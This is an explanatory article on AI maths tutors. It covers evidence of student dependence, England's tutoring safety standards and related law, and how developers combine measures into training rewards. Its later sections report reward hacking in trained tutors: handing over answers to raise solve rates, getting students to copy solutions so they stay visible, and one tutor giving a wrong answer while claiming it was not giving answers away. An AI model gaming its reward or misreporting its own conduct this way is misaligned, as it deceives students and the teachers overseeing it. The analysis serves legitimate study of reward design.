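A Stanford review from November 2026 includes a study with a more convincing comparison, described in EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning*. An American maths platform had some practice problems in text, which students could easily enter into a chatbot, and others based on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. Their results on text problems in supervised tests also fell relative to those on graph problems. A general loss of interest in maths should have affected both kinds, so it can't easily explain the gap.

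EdexLive describes another Stanford experiment, on creative tasks. Researchers gave groups of Brazilian middle-school students different levels of access to an AI tool, then took it away. Students who had used it for the first task lost their advantage on the second. Most people do worse without a useful tool, so this alone isn't dependence. But the students who had relied on it most did worse than students who had never had it, which is closer to a real loss of ability. If students chose how much to rely on the tool, though, those who found the task hardest may have relied on it most.

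The evidence on emotional dependence comes mostly from adults and general chatbots. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who chose to use it for longer tended to finish the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but people who were already becoming lonelier may have used it more. Students are less likely to confide in an AI maths tutor than in a general chatbot, but a student who talks to one alone every evening could still start to treat it as company.

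None of this supports keeping students away from AI altogether. The Chinese pupils who took their time lost little, and the Stanford review found better, though inconsistent, results when students used AI for explanations, practice and feedback on their own work. But the evidence suggests watching how quickly students finish their homework. If the fifteen-year-old's worksheet used to take her an hour and now takes twenty minutes, her teacher has reason to ask how she is doing it.

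### When the people around the student disagree

Everyone involved in the fifteen-year-old's tutoring could say they want what is best for her, but their aims differ. On the evening before the test, she wants to finish. Her parents want her to pass and to be asleep by half past eleven. Her teacher wants to know which problems she can't do. The school wants good exam results and no scandal involving a chatbot, and the company that makes the tutor wants the school to renew its contract.

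Teachers also have an interest in how an AI tutor helps, because they use students' wrong answers to decide what to explain again. If the tutor gives a student the right answers, or coaches her through every step, her homework will be perfect and the teacher can't see what she misunderstood. In the Chinese study, homework scores had once predicted exam results, but after AI spread, the pupils with the highest homework scores were more likely to do worse in exams. The tutor could tell the teacher that the student needed three hints and had confused area with perimeter, though the student might prefer the teacher not to know.

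Schools and students disagreed more directly in the Tennessee trial, where Khanmigo acted as a coach and didn't give answers. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Students could ignore the tutor and carry on with their exercises, and the adults' decision about what was good for them had little effect on what they did.

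Developers and schools can disagree about how much time students should spend on a platform. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports the British government's worry that education platforms use game-like features to increase screen time. Companies can defend these features, such as streaks, as encouragement to practise.

Governments have their own interests in AI tutors. England's Department for Education, for example, is both paying for tutors and setting standards for them. In 2026 it invited companies to build AI tutoring tools for pupils in Years 9 and 10, who are mostly 13 to 15. The department's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* sets out a plan for up to eight companies to test tools in schools under teachers' supervision, with successful ones available nationally from 2027. The department hopes to reach up to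 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, many of whose families can't afford a private tutor. Without an imperfect AI tutor, those pupils may have no tutor at all. That is a good reason to build one, but it also creates a temptation to approve one too early.

In November 2026, the education minister Paul Waugh told MPs that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). That is compatible with the department's programme if he meant general-purpose chatbots and not tools built for classrooms. Pupils and parents may find it hard to tell the two apart, since a classroom tutor may run on the same model as a general-purpose chatbot.

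No rule can satisfy everyone, but some conflicts have sensible defaults. Parents can reasonably decide when the tutor switches off at night. The teacher can decide whether a worksheet is for practice or assessment, and set the amount of help to match. The student should be able to say what she is working towards and see what the tutor reports about her. The developer knows the most about how the product works, but it is the party with money at stake, so it has the weakest claim to judge her welfare alone.

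### What England's standards ask for

The Department for Education has made some of these decisions in its product safety standards. Davies (2026) explains in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that the January update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Many of the changes reflected what students had said in a consultation, so the rules are based partly on students' own views of what is good for them. Davies suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the standards.

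On cognitive development, *Generative AI* rules out final answers and complete worked examples by default, with exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing what a learner already knows. Read strictly, this rule would stop a tutor from showing a beginner the solution to a different garden problem before she tries her own, even though such examples often help beginners most. The department also wants developers to publish a plan for their product's effect on child development, including the outcomes they will measure.

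Products should detect when a pupil offloads her thinking. Signs include pasting text into an answer box and accepting an auto-complete suggestion of more than a few words. These are reasonable signs for most pupils, but a pupil with a disability may dictate her answer in another program and paste it in, or use auto-complete because typing is slow. A report that counted this as offloading would make the pupils who need the most support appear to be making the least effort.

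The department wants to prevent emotional dependence, so it says a tutor shouldn't imply that it is a person. The tutor should avoid names, characters and phrases such as "I think", except in a short role-play with a teaching purpose. It also shouldn't try to build a personal relationship with pupils, and should remind them that AI can't replace people. The cartoon teachers that seemed to attract pupils to Goblins would be hard to fit within these rules. The department has chosen to give up some engagement to reduce the risk of attachment, and there is little direct evidence on whether that is the right choice for a maths tutor.

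Tutors should also have time limits that a learner can't bypass. When she reaches the limit, the session ends and she can't start another until a teacher or administrator resets it. If the fifteen-year-old reaches hers at eleven at night, she will probably have to go to bed with the problem unfinished. This is plainly paternalistic, and it is easier to defend for a child at night than at four in the afternoon.

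The department expects products to detect signs of distress, including negative language, sudden increases in requests for help, late-night use and repeated refusals to end a session. The tutor should then direct the learner to people who can help and, where needed, alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils. But it shouldn't encourage pupils to talk about personal or emotional matters. This approach is defensible for software that can't look after a child, although a lonely pupil who gets a list of contacts in reply may feel dismissed.

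Besides flattery, the section on manipulation rules out using guilt or fear to motivate a pupil, telling her that her classmates have already finished, and threatening her with a loss if she doesn't complete something. Warning her that she is about to lose her 200-day streak comes close to such a threat, but a simple completion badge is acceptable.

### Where the law applies

The standards are guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by failing to meet them. However, *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government plans to run a certification scheme itself and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

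Several British laws already apply to some or all tutors. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers AI services that let users share content with other users or that search live websites. Those services must assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful material, such as encouragement of self-harm. A tutor that does neither may fall outside these duties. Data protection law limits what data a company may collect and how it may use them, and has a special code for services that children use. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination against disabled people, so a tutor that penalises a disabled pupil for pasting in dictated answers could cause legal trouble for its supplier or the school.

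These laws deal mainly with harmful content, personal data and unfair treatment. They don't cover whether a tutor may give a pupil the answer to her homework.

Laws elsewhere regulate a tutor's behaviour more directly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that infer students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this second ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from the content of typed messages. A tutor could therefore detect that a pupil has typed "I give up", but one that inferred boredom from her voice would probably be illegal in an EU classroom.

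A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her at least every three hours of continuous use that she should take a break and that she is not talking to a person. The law is aimed at chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably doesn't cover a plain algebra tutor, but it might cover a tutor with a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations.

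## Combining several measures in one reward

England's standards ask developers to name the outcomes they will measure, and a developer who cares about learning, engagement and welfare will need to measure several. But training pushes up a single number, so the developer has to combine these measures into one reward. That means deciding how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another.

The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. A second measure can correct a bad ranking by the first. In the earlier table of replies to the garden problem, ranking by thumbs-ups alone put warm praise above the guiding question. If tomorrow's test counts equally, the question averages 52.5% and the praise 45%. The full answer still scores highest, at 60%, but it would fall below the question if the test had a large enough weight.

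### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists studied this problem in people's pay long before it arose in chatbot training. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

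In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school can pay a bonus only for the first. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for a little more work on basic skills is:

best bonus = value of basic skills − (value of higher-order thinking × effort displaced)

"Effort displaced" is how much work on thinking skills the teacher drops for each extra hour on basic skills. Suppose an extra hour on either is worth 10 to the school. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best bonus is 5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero, and the school should pay a fixed salary even though it has a perfect test. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that an extra hour on basic skills leads to half an hour more on thinking skills,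 the best bonus rises to 15.

A fixed salary works in this model only because teachers will do some good teaching without a bonus. A language model's earlier training and its instructions play a roughly similar role. If the language model already teaches fairly well, a developer with a poor measure may do best to train only lightly on that measure, for example with a heavy penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a lecture reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström similarly advises employers to use weaker incentives so that people don't concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure.

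Bonuses can also corrupt the measure they are based on. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. An AI tutor rewarded for correct practice answers can similarly increase its reward by solving the problems for the student.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. A chatbot doesn't get tired, but its replies have limited length and the student has limited time, so it still has to choose what to prioritise. Suppose that two qualities of a tutor matter equally, that each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the reward measures only one. If the tutor's behaviour is driven half by the reward and half by the developer's real aims, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort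 instead of 50%. If the reward's share is 80%, the unmeasured quality gets only 4%.

Measuring the second quality fixes this only if its weight is right. If the reward drives 80% of behaviour and the second quality has half the weight it should, that quality still gets only about 26% of the effort.

Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is inevitable under any training method, but their conclusion assumes that each quality needs separate effort. A good guiding question can improve a student's algebra and her confidence at once. Rewarding one then helps the other, as in the case where a school should pay the larger bonus.

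### What happens when a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad the results of an incomplete reward can get. In its model, a person values several qualities and is always better off with more of any of them, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of everything. She gives a machine a reward that covers only some of these qualities, and the machine maximizes it.

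Their main theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each quality brings smaller benefits as it increases. It also requires that at least one quality left out of the reward can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than any level she names, however sensible the reward looked at the start. The theorem doesn't specify how soon this happens.

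Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The user's total benefit is the sum of the system's scores on four qualities, and the squares of those scores can't add up to more than 100. The same arithmetic applies to an imaginary tutor whose four qualities are correct practice answers, completed sessions, lasting understanding and the student's ability to work alone. The table shows where training ends if no score can fall below zero.

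| Qualities in the reward | Score on each of these | Score on each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Three | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Four | 5 | none left out | 20 |

Suppose the tutor starts with 1 for practice answers, 1 for completed sessions and 7 for each of the other two, a total of 16. The developer rewards only practice answers and sessions. If the tutor gives up the other two equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the other two reach 0. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward has no reason to stop.

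Adding a third quality to the reward would leave the student better off than at the start. But the total of 17.3 assumes that the student's ability to work alone can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, and letting it fall increased the tutor's reward even slightly, training would push it that low and the total would end near 7.

Real AI tutors meet some of these assumptions better than others. Their rewards leave out things that matter, and a student's time is limited. Some of the omitted qualities can fall further than others. A student can't unlearn much algebra in one session, but she can come to depend on the tutor or give up maths. The assumption of relentless optimization fits a chatbot much better than a program that chooses among a few expert-written hints, because the program can do no worse than its worst hint, while the chatbot has no such limit.

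Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine could hold every missing quality constant, which is hard if nobody has listed them. Or the person could update the reward regularly, each time including the qualities where a little more would now help her most. A developer could do this by moving weight from practice answers to independent work once students get most practice problems right. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only in small steps, and only if the machine doesn't reduce a missing quality when doing so brings no extra reward. The developer also has to measure the missing qualities now and then, because choosing the next reward requires knowing how students are really doing.

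A measure added to fix one problem can cause another. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a tutor they trained only on what students learn had no incentive to encourage students or build rapport. A score for encouragement would provide that incentive, but if the score mostly reflects warm phrases, the tutor can raise it by praising a wrong equation.

### How CK-12 built its reward

The designers of CK-12's practice software told Schmucker and colleagues that they wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement. The software could observe neither. With subject experts, the researchers listed seven measures that they could calculate from its logs:

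- whether the student got the question right on her second try, after seeing a piece of help
- her estimated ability, based on her first answers throughout the session and on how hard the questions were
- whether she completed the session
- the share of later questions she got right first time
- whether she got the next question right first time
- how long she took over later questions
- how confident she said she felt at the end, on a three-point scale

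They put two of these into the reward:

reward = 0.4 × success on the second try + 0.6 × estimated ability

The reward included success on the second try, to keep students engaged by getting them past the current question, and students' estimated ability, to favour help that also taught them something they could use on other questions.

The software first chose help at random to learn what effect each piece had. The measures were only loosely related. Across 1,336 biology questions, help that raised success on the second try also tended to raise estimated ability, but the correlation was only 0.27. The correlation between success on the second try and success on the next question was 0.04. Students' confidence was barely related to any other measure, perhaps because the software gives harder questions to students who are doing well.

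One question about proteins in cell membranes shows how the measures can conflict. After reading a paragraph from the lesson, 77% of students got it right on their second try, compared with 69% after a hint that "mono-" means single or alone. But the students who saw the hint had higher estimated ability over the session (0.195 versus 0.088). This makes sense because a student can use the meaning of a prefix again, but a difference in ability of that size could easily be chance. Two other pieces of help for this question did worse than no help.

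The researchers then looked at the 178 biology questions where the choice of help detectably affected students' ability. For each objective, they estimated how students would do if the software always chose the help that best served that objective.

| What the software tried to raise | Right on second try | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second try only | 67.2% | 0.250 |
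| Ability only | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

The combined reward did three percentage points better on second tries than training for ability alone, with no measurable loss in ability, but 3.5 points worse than training for second tries alone. Every trained version beat random choice on both measures, so a badly run system can often improve on both before it has to trade one for the other. The margins of error for ability were wide, about 0.11 either way, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

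### When the better measure is too noisy

A student's estimated ability reflects learning more closely than success on a question they have just had help with. But a single hint has a small effect on a whole session, and sessions differ for many other reasons. Schmucker and colleagues detected a difference between pieces of help for about 70% of questions when they measured success on the second try, but for only 11% when they measured estimated ability.

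Their biology figures show why. On second tries, the gap between the best and worst help for a question averaged 0.23, and the standard deviation among students was about 0.47. For ability, the gap was 0.30 but the standard deviation was 1.9, so telling the best help from the worst would take roughly nine times as many students. The real number is probably higher, because noise inflates the gap between the best and worst averages.

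When the researchers trained the software directly on ability, it often chose help that had looked good by luck and did poorly with other students. So they had it choose, separately for each question, between the help with the highest combined reward and the help with the best record on second tries. It used the help with the best record on second tries unless a statistical test showed that the other option's combined reward was clearly higher.

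So for many questions the software followed the simpler target. Across all 1,336 biology questions, training for the combined reward instead of second tries alone changed success on the second try from 66.6% to 66.4% and estimated ability from 0.101 to 0.104. Including ability in the reward made almost no difference to the averages, although a school that read the formula would think ability mattered most.

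In their review, Adak and colleagues describe a common problem in training tutors: frequent rewards are "learnable but gameable", while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisy.

### The live test

The live trial of 166,000 practice sessions took place in spring and summer 2023. The table shows how much better students did in each course with the trained choices than with random ones.

| Course | Right on second try (points) | Estimated ability | Sessions completed (points) |
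|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +9.8 | +0.147 | +3.6 |
| Life science | +8.3 | +0.193 | +4.3 |
| Physical science | +7.4 | +0.052 | +2.6 |
| Earth science | +6.5 | +0.152 | +3.5 |
| Chemistry | +4.5 | +0.084 | +2.3 |
| Physics | +4.0 | +0.058 | +1.1 |

The gains on second tries are large and clear in every course. In biology, the share of sessions left incomplete fell by about a ninth. The gains in ability are much smaller, under a tenth of a standard deviation in biology, and in physics the gains in both ability and completion could be due to chance. These improvements are still useful, given that the software only had to choose better among the help it already had. But it was compared with random choice, so the test doesn't show whether it chose better than a good teacher would.

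Some of the gain on second tries may not come from learning. When students had to type the answer, the trained software revealed its first letter about a third of the time. On multiple-choice questions, it removed a wrong option 27% of the time. A student who guesses again among the three remaining options has a one in three chance of being right, and removing another wrong option raises that to one in two. A correct guess increases the reward even if the student learns nothing.

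The ability term was supposed to balance that, but all seven measures cover only the current session, so none shows what students remember later. CK-12 could measure retention by repeating a few missed questions when students come back a week later.

### Weights express a judgement

Suppose two hints have these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Hint | Success on second try | Ability |
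|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With CK-12's weights, A scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58 and B scores 0.56, so the software would choose A. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.57, so it would choose B. If w is the weight on the second try and 1 − w the weight on ability, A gains 0.2w over B on the second try and loses 0.1(1 − w) on ability, so A scores higher only if w is more than one third.

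More data would give better estimates of the four scores, but it can't show whether w should be 0.3 or 0.4. That depends on how much it matters that a student gets past this question today compared with how she does on the rest. In the question about membrane proteins, the paragraph beats the hint only if the second try has more than about 57% of the weight. Schmucker and colleagues chose 40% with subject experts after seeing how each weight would affect both measures. This is sensible because people find it easier to judge results than to pick a number in the abstract. A teacher preparing students for an exam might still have chosen differently.

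A measure's weight can also differ from its actual influence because measures have different scales. Success on the second try runs from 0 to 1, but estimated ability can be negative or well above 1. In biology, choosing the best help instead of the worst changes the reward by about 0.09 through success on the second try and 0.18 through estimated ability. Ability therefore has twice the influence on the choice, although its weight is only one and a half times as large.

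*PEARL*, which trained its tutor on eight measures, warns that plain averaging can let the measures that vary most dominate training. Its method compares several dialogues about the same problem, rescales each measure by how much it varies among them, and averages the eight with equal weights. *EduAlign* (2025), which rewards helpfulness, personalisation and creativity separately, also describes rescaling its measures before adding them up.

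Rescaling the measures can make a small difference count as much as a large one. For example, if two dialogues score 0.70 and 0.72 for accuracy and 0.2 and 0.8 for guidance, rescaling makes the two differences equal. *PEARL* reduces this problem by first rounding each score to one of five levels, so that 0.70 and 0.72 become the same. In its tests with simulated students, the tutor's average score from a separate AI judge rose from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. Most measures improved only modestly, but the score for getting students to reflect on their own thinking rose from 37.0 to 82.6. The tests didn't compare equal weights with other weights, so they don't show that equal weights are best.

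### Hard limits and ranked priorities

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another. That is fine for two measures of progress, but few parents would accept a tutor that frightened some students even if it helped others finish more exercises. A developer can set a hard limit that an option must meet before its other scores count. *PEARL* sets one for completeness, so an incomplete tutoring dialogue earns nothing on any of the eight measures. Developers can use the same kind of limit, or a penalty, to discourage tutors from giving away answers.

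Another approach is to rank the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes training methods that maximize the reward for the top objective first, then the reward for the next one without reducing the first, and so on. The paper also uses these methods to impose safety constraints.

Suppose a third hint, C, scores 0.6 on the second try and 0.54 on ability. The table shows which hint each rule would choose.

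| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.4 on second try and 0.6 on ability | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on second try and 0.8 on ability | B |
| Highest ability, if second-try success is at least 0.6 | C |
| Ability first, second try to break ties | B |
| Second try first, ability to break ties | A |

C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. When the second try has a weight of one third, A and B tie at about 0.567 and C scores 0.56. At any other weight, A or B leads C by more. C is still a reasonable compromise, and a developer who wants at least 60% of students to succeed on their second try would prefer it.

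Strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a weighted sum: it lets a tiny gain on the top measure outweigh any loss on the others. If ability comes first, the software would choose a hint that scores 0.601 on ability over one that scores 0.600, even if students almost never succeeded on their second try after the higher-scoring hint and always did after the other. Real measures almost never tie, so the lower priorities would hardly matter. A threshold helps. If the developer counts any ability score of at least 0.52 as good enough, B and C both qualify, and the software chooses C because students do better on their second try after it.

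Limits work badly with noisy measures. If a hint's true success rate is 62% and a developer tests it on 100 students, the hint has about a one in three chance of scoring below 60% and failing the limit by bad luck. Estimated ability in CK-12's data is far noisier. A limit is more useful where a breach is easy to recognise, such as when a tutor tells a student that a wrong answer is right.

Training with limits and rankings can also be harder. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found tasks on which an established method fails, and proposed another that solves them but is sensitive to one of its settings. According to the paper, a weighted sum can work very well if a developer can find suitable weights, because every standard training method can use it. For a tutor, it probably makes sense to set limits on the few things that no gain elsewhere should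 justify, such as making false statements or ignoring a student in distress, and to combine the other measures in a weighted sum.

### Choosing weights from later results

A developer could also choose weights by checking which short-term measures predict the outcome it cares about, such as results on a test next term. Researchers call the resulting formula a surrogate index. If estimated ability predicted those results well and success on the second try barely predicted them, ability would get nearly all the weight. The developer wouldn't have to guess how measures from the session relate to the test results, but it would still have to judge how much the test matters compared with the student's mood or free time.

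*Evaluating for the long term (2026)*, which collects lessons from companies that use such formulas, warns that the formulas need their own long experiments. Students who finish more sessions may do better next term because they were keener to begin with, and a formula based only on their records would then give completion too much weight. A company that sets the weights from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the formula has measures, and many companies don't have enough. CK-12 would need at least two long experiments for its present reward and at least seven to use every measure on its list.

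The companies also found that these formulas go out of date and work well only for the kind of change they were built on. Weights that CK-12 learned from trials of hints could be wrong for a new chatbot or a streak feature. A chatbot might raise second-try success by giving students the answer, and the old formula would then predict that they will do better next term.

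## Rewarding a tutor for what the student can do afterwards

A chatbot that raises second-try success by giving students the answer would look much worse if it were judged on whether they could then solve a problem alone. A developer could reward the tutor for that later result. But training takes thousands of conversations, each followed by a test, and no school would let that many students use a partly trained tutor. Researchers therefore use a simulated student, a language model that plays the learner and then takes the test.

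### Training against a simulated student

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a maths tutor called TutorRL in this way, for about $400 of computing per run. The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. The student was another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers kept only problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time, so that the tutor had something to add. Training then repeats these steps:

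1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 messages. The program chooses at random whether the student opens with an attempt or the tutor speaks first.
2. The student writes out a solution eight times, with the conversation still in front of it. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
3. A third model judges the conversation twice for giving away the answer and twice for style, such as whether the student does most of the talking. All four verdicts have to be favourable.
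4. The program turns the solve rate and the verdicts into one reward for the whole conversation.
5. After eight conversations about the same problem, training makes the tutor's messages in the above-average ones more likely and its messages in the others less likely.

Every message in a successful conversation gets the same credit, so training can reward a question that doesn't help until several messages later. It also rewards any useless messages in the same conversation.

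The student model's weights never change, so it can do better after the conversation only because its input now contains more text. "Learning" here therefore means something much narrower than it does for a person.

### How large the penalty has to be

TutorRL's reward is the solve rate, minus a penalty if any verdict is unfavourable. The developer chooses the size of the penalty, written λ (lambda):

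reward = solve rate after the conversation − λ if a judge rejects the teaching

Suppose the tutor states the answer. The student copies it and is right every time, but the judges object, so the reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor teaches without giving the answer away and the student then succeeds 45% of the time, the reward is 0.45. Teaching therefore earns more only if λ is greater than 0.55.

The threshold depends on the problem. If teaching brings the student's success rate to only 10%, λ has to exceed 0.9. With a penalty of 0.75, a tutor that maximized its reward would teach the first problem but state the answer to this one. A good human tutor might also show a struggling beginner the solution, but this tutor would do it because copying scores well on the test, whether or not the student could use the solution again.

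A judge that misses some handovers raises the average reward for telling. If it catches 60% of them, telling earns 1 − 0.6λ on average, and λ has to exceed about 0.92 before teaching earns more on the first problem. But the tutor can't always hand over a correct answer, because the untrained model solves only about 66% of these problems by itself. If the student copies whatever it is told and the judge catches every handover, telling earns about 0.66 − λ, and a penalty just above 0.21 is enough.

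Small differences in reward can also have large effects, because this training method rescales the eight rewards by how much they vary. If the tutor tells the answer in four conversations and earns 0.50 in each, and teaches in the other four and earns 0.45, the rescaling reinforces telling as strongly as if it had earned 1. A penalty slightly below the threshold may therefore do almost nothing to discourage telling.

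### More solved problems or fewer answers given away

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions of the tutor with different penalties and tested each on 500 new problems. A model from another family judged whether the tutor had given away the solution, to avoid giving a good score to a tutor that had only learned to satisfy the training judge.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with answer handover |
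|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor went from giving away the answer in fewer than a third of conversations before training to nine out of ten afterwards. The student's score rose 36 points, from about 25% to around 60%, which is close to the tutor's own 66% and roughly what copying would produce.

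Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the solve rate by 5 points and handover by 64. Raising it further to 1.5 lowers the solve rate by another 10 points but handover by only 20 more. These drops in solve rate may not mean that the student learns less. The student takes the test on the problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's messages still visible, so the solve rate measures performance with help.

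The results don't change smoothly as the penalty rises. The tutor with a penalty of 1 gave away more answers than the one with 0.75, and the 8-point gap is too large for the choice of test problems to explain. The training runs probably differed by chance, so this evidence is a poor basis for choosing between 0.75 and 1.25.

A stricter rule gives every rejected conversation a reward of −λ, however well the student does. With λ = 1, the tutor gave away 5.3% of answers and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points. When it could also plan in private before each message, it gave away 6.9% of answers and raised the solve rate by 20.5 points.

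In one conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as an example of good guidance, the tutor gives away a wrong answer, which shows what the judges could miss. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number must have been 81, so the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor, trained with a penalty of 0.75, leads the student to 81 and says that this is the final answer. It also says that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates the student on working it out alone. The judges' instructions covered handover and style, and mathematical errors could lower the reward only through the student's solve rate.

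### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, changed the test in a later method called EDUARDO. After the conversation, the student gets a new problem that needs the same approach. For example, a student who has discussed the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 then has to find it for 34,034. Copying the first answer, 53, would be wrong because the second answer is 50.

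Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants and then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept a variant only if the two answers matched and it was about as hard for the student model as the original. This gave them 8,671 pairs of problems.

Before the test, the program also replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)", so the student can see only what it wrote itself. If the tutor in the garden problem writes w(w + 3) = 40 and the student replies "OK, thanks", the student can see only its reply during the test, not the equation. If the student worked out that equation in its own message, it can reuse the method for a garden of 54 square metres.

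The reward starts from the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement, which education researchers call the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

The program measures the student's solve rate on the new problem before and after the conversation, each time over 16 attempts with no help. A student who goes from 0.25 to 0.40 has made up 0.15 of a possible 0.75, a normalised gain of 0.20. Going from 0.70 to 0.76 is also a gain of 0.20, so the tutor has as much reason to help with hard problems as with easy ones. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.10 gives a reward of −0.15.

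A tutor must pass two tests, which Macina and colleagues call gates, before the student's gain counts. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not give away the solution. A judge model votes three times on each gate, and a tutor that fails either one gets a reward of −0.2 however much the student improved. The correctness gate also rejects a tutor that leaves a student's mistake uncorrected or dictates words for the student to repeat, and it should have rejected the tutor in the calculator conversation.

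Finally, the program reduces positive gains if the tutor writes messages longer than 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If every message were 300 tokens long, a gain of 0.20 would count as 0.10. The tutor's private reasoning has a separate allowance.

### Why the tutor went on telling

To test whether a new problem and hidden messages are enough to make handover pointless, Macina and colleagues trained several versions of a tutor with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), leaving out one part of the method each time. The last column shows how often a separate model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's at the same point in a conversation.

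| Version | Normalised gain | Answer handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution twice as often, and the student improved almost exactly as much. A reward based only on learning couldn't separate the two tutors, because this student improved by about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it.

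Hiding the tutor's words removes the benefit of giving the student the answer but doesn't penalise the tutor for doing so. Training changes behaviour by comparing rewards, so if a conversation earns 0.24 whether or not the tutor gives the answer, the tutor keeps the habit of answering from its earlier training. With the gates, a tutor that teaches earns about 0.24, and one that the judge catches giving the answer earns −0.2.

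A tutor can also keep its solution visible during the test by getting the student to write it in a message, since the student's own messages aren't hidden. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and then ask the student to repeat it. A student who copies out a full solution keeps a worked example, which can help with a variant that differs only in its numbers. The correctness gate forbids this kind of dictation, but nothing prevented it in the version without gates.

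The 13% for the version with visible messages is misleading, because 27% of the tutor's messages in that version reached the student empty and so couldn't reveal anything. They were empty because the tutor had used up its allowance on private reasoning.

Even with the full method, the tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The researchers used a different judge for testing than for training, so the training judge might have passed some of these conversations. Their largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, handed over the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. In another model, the method clearly reduced handover, from 98% to 32%.

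Macina and colleagues trained each version in the table only once, at one model size. Their margins of error account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs. TutorRL's results moved 8 points in the wrong direction between two penalties, so chance differences of that size seem possible here too. The 30-point gap between tutors with and without gates is much larger, but the smaller gaps in the table need to be replicated before a developer relies on them.

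### What training added and removed

EDUARDO's training did not specify which teaching methods it should prefer, so Macina and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter tutor's teaching moves before and after training, in 100 simulated situations based on real tutoring sessions. The table shows the share of each kind of move.

| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
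| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
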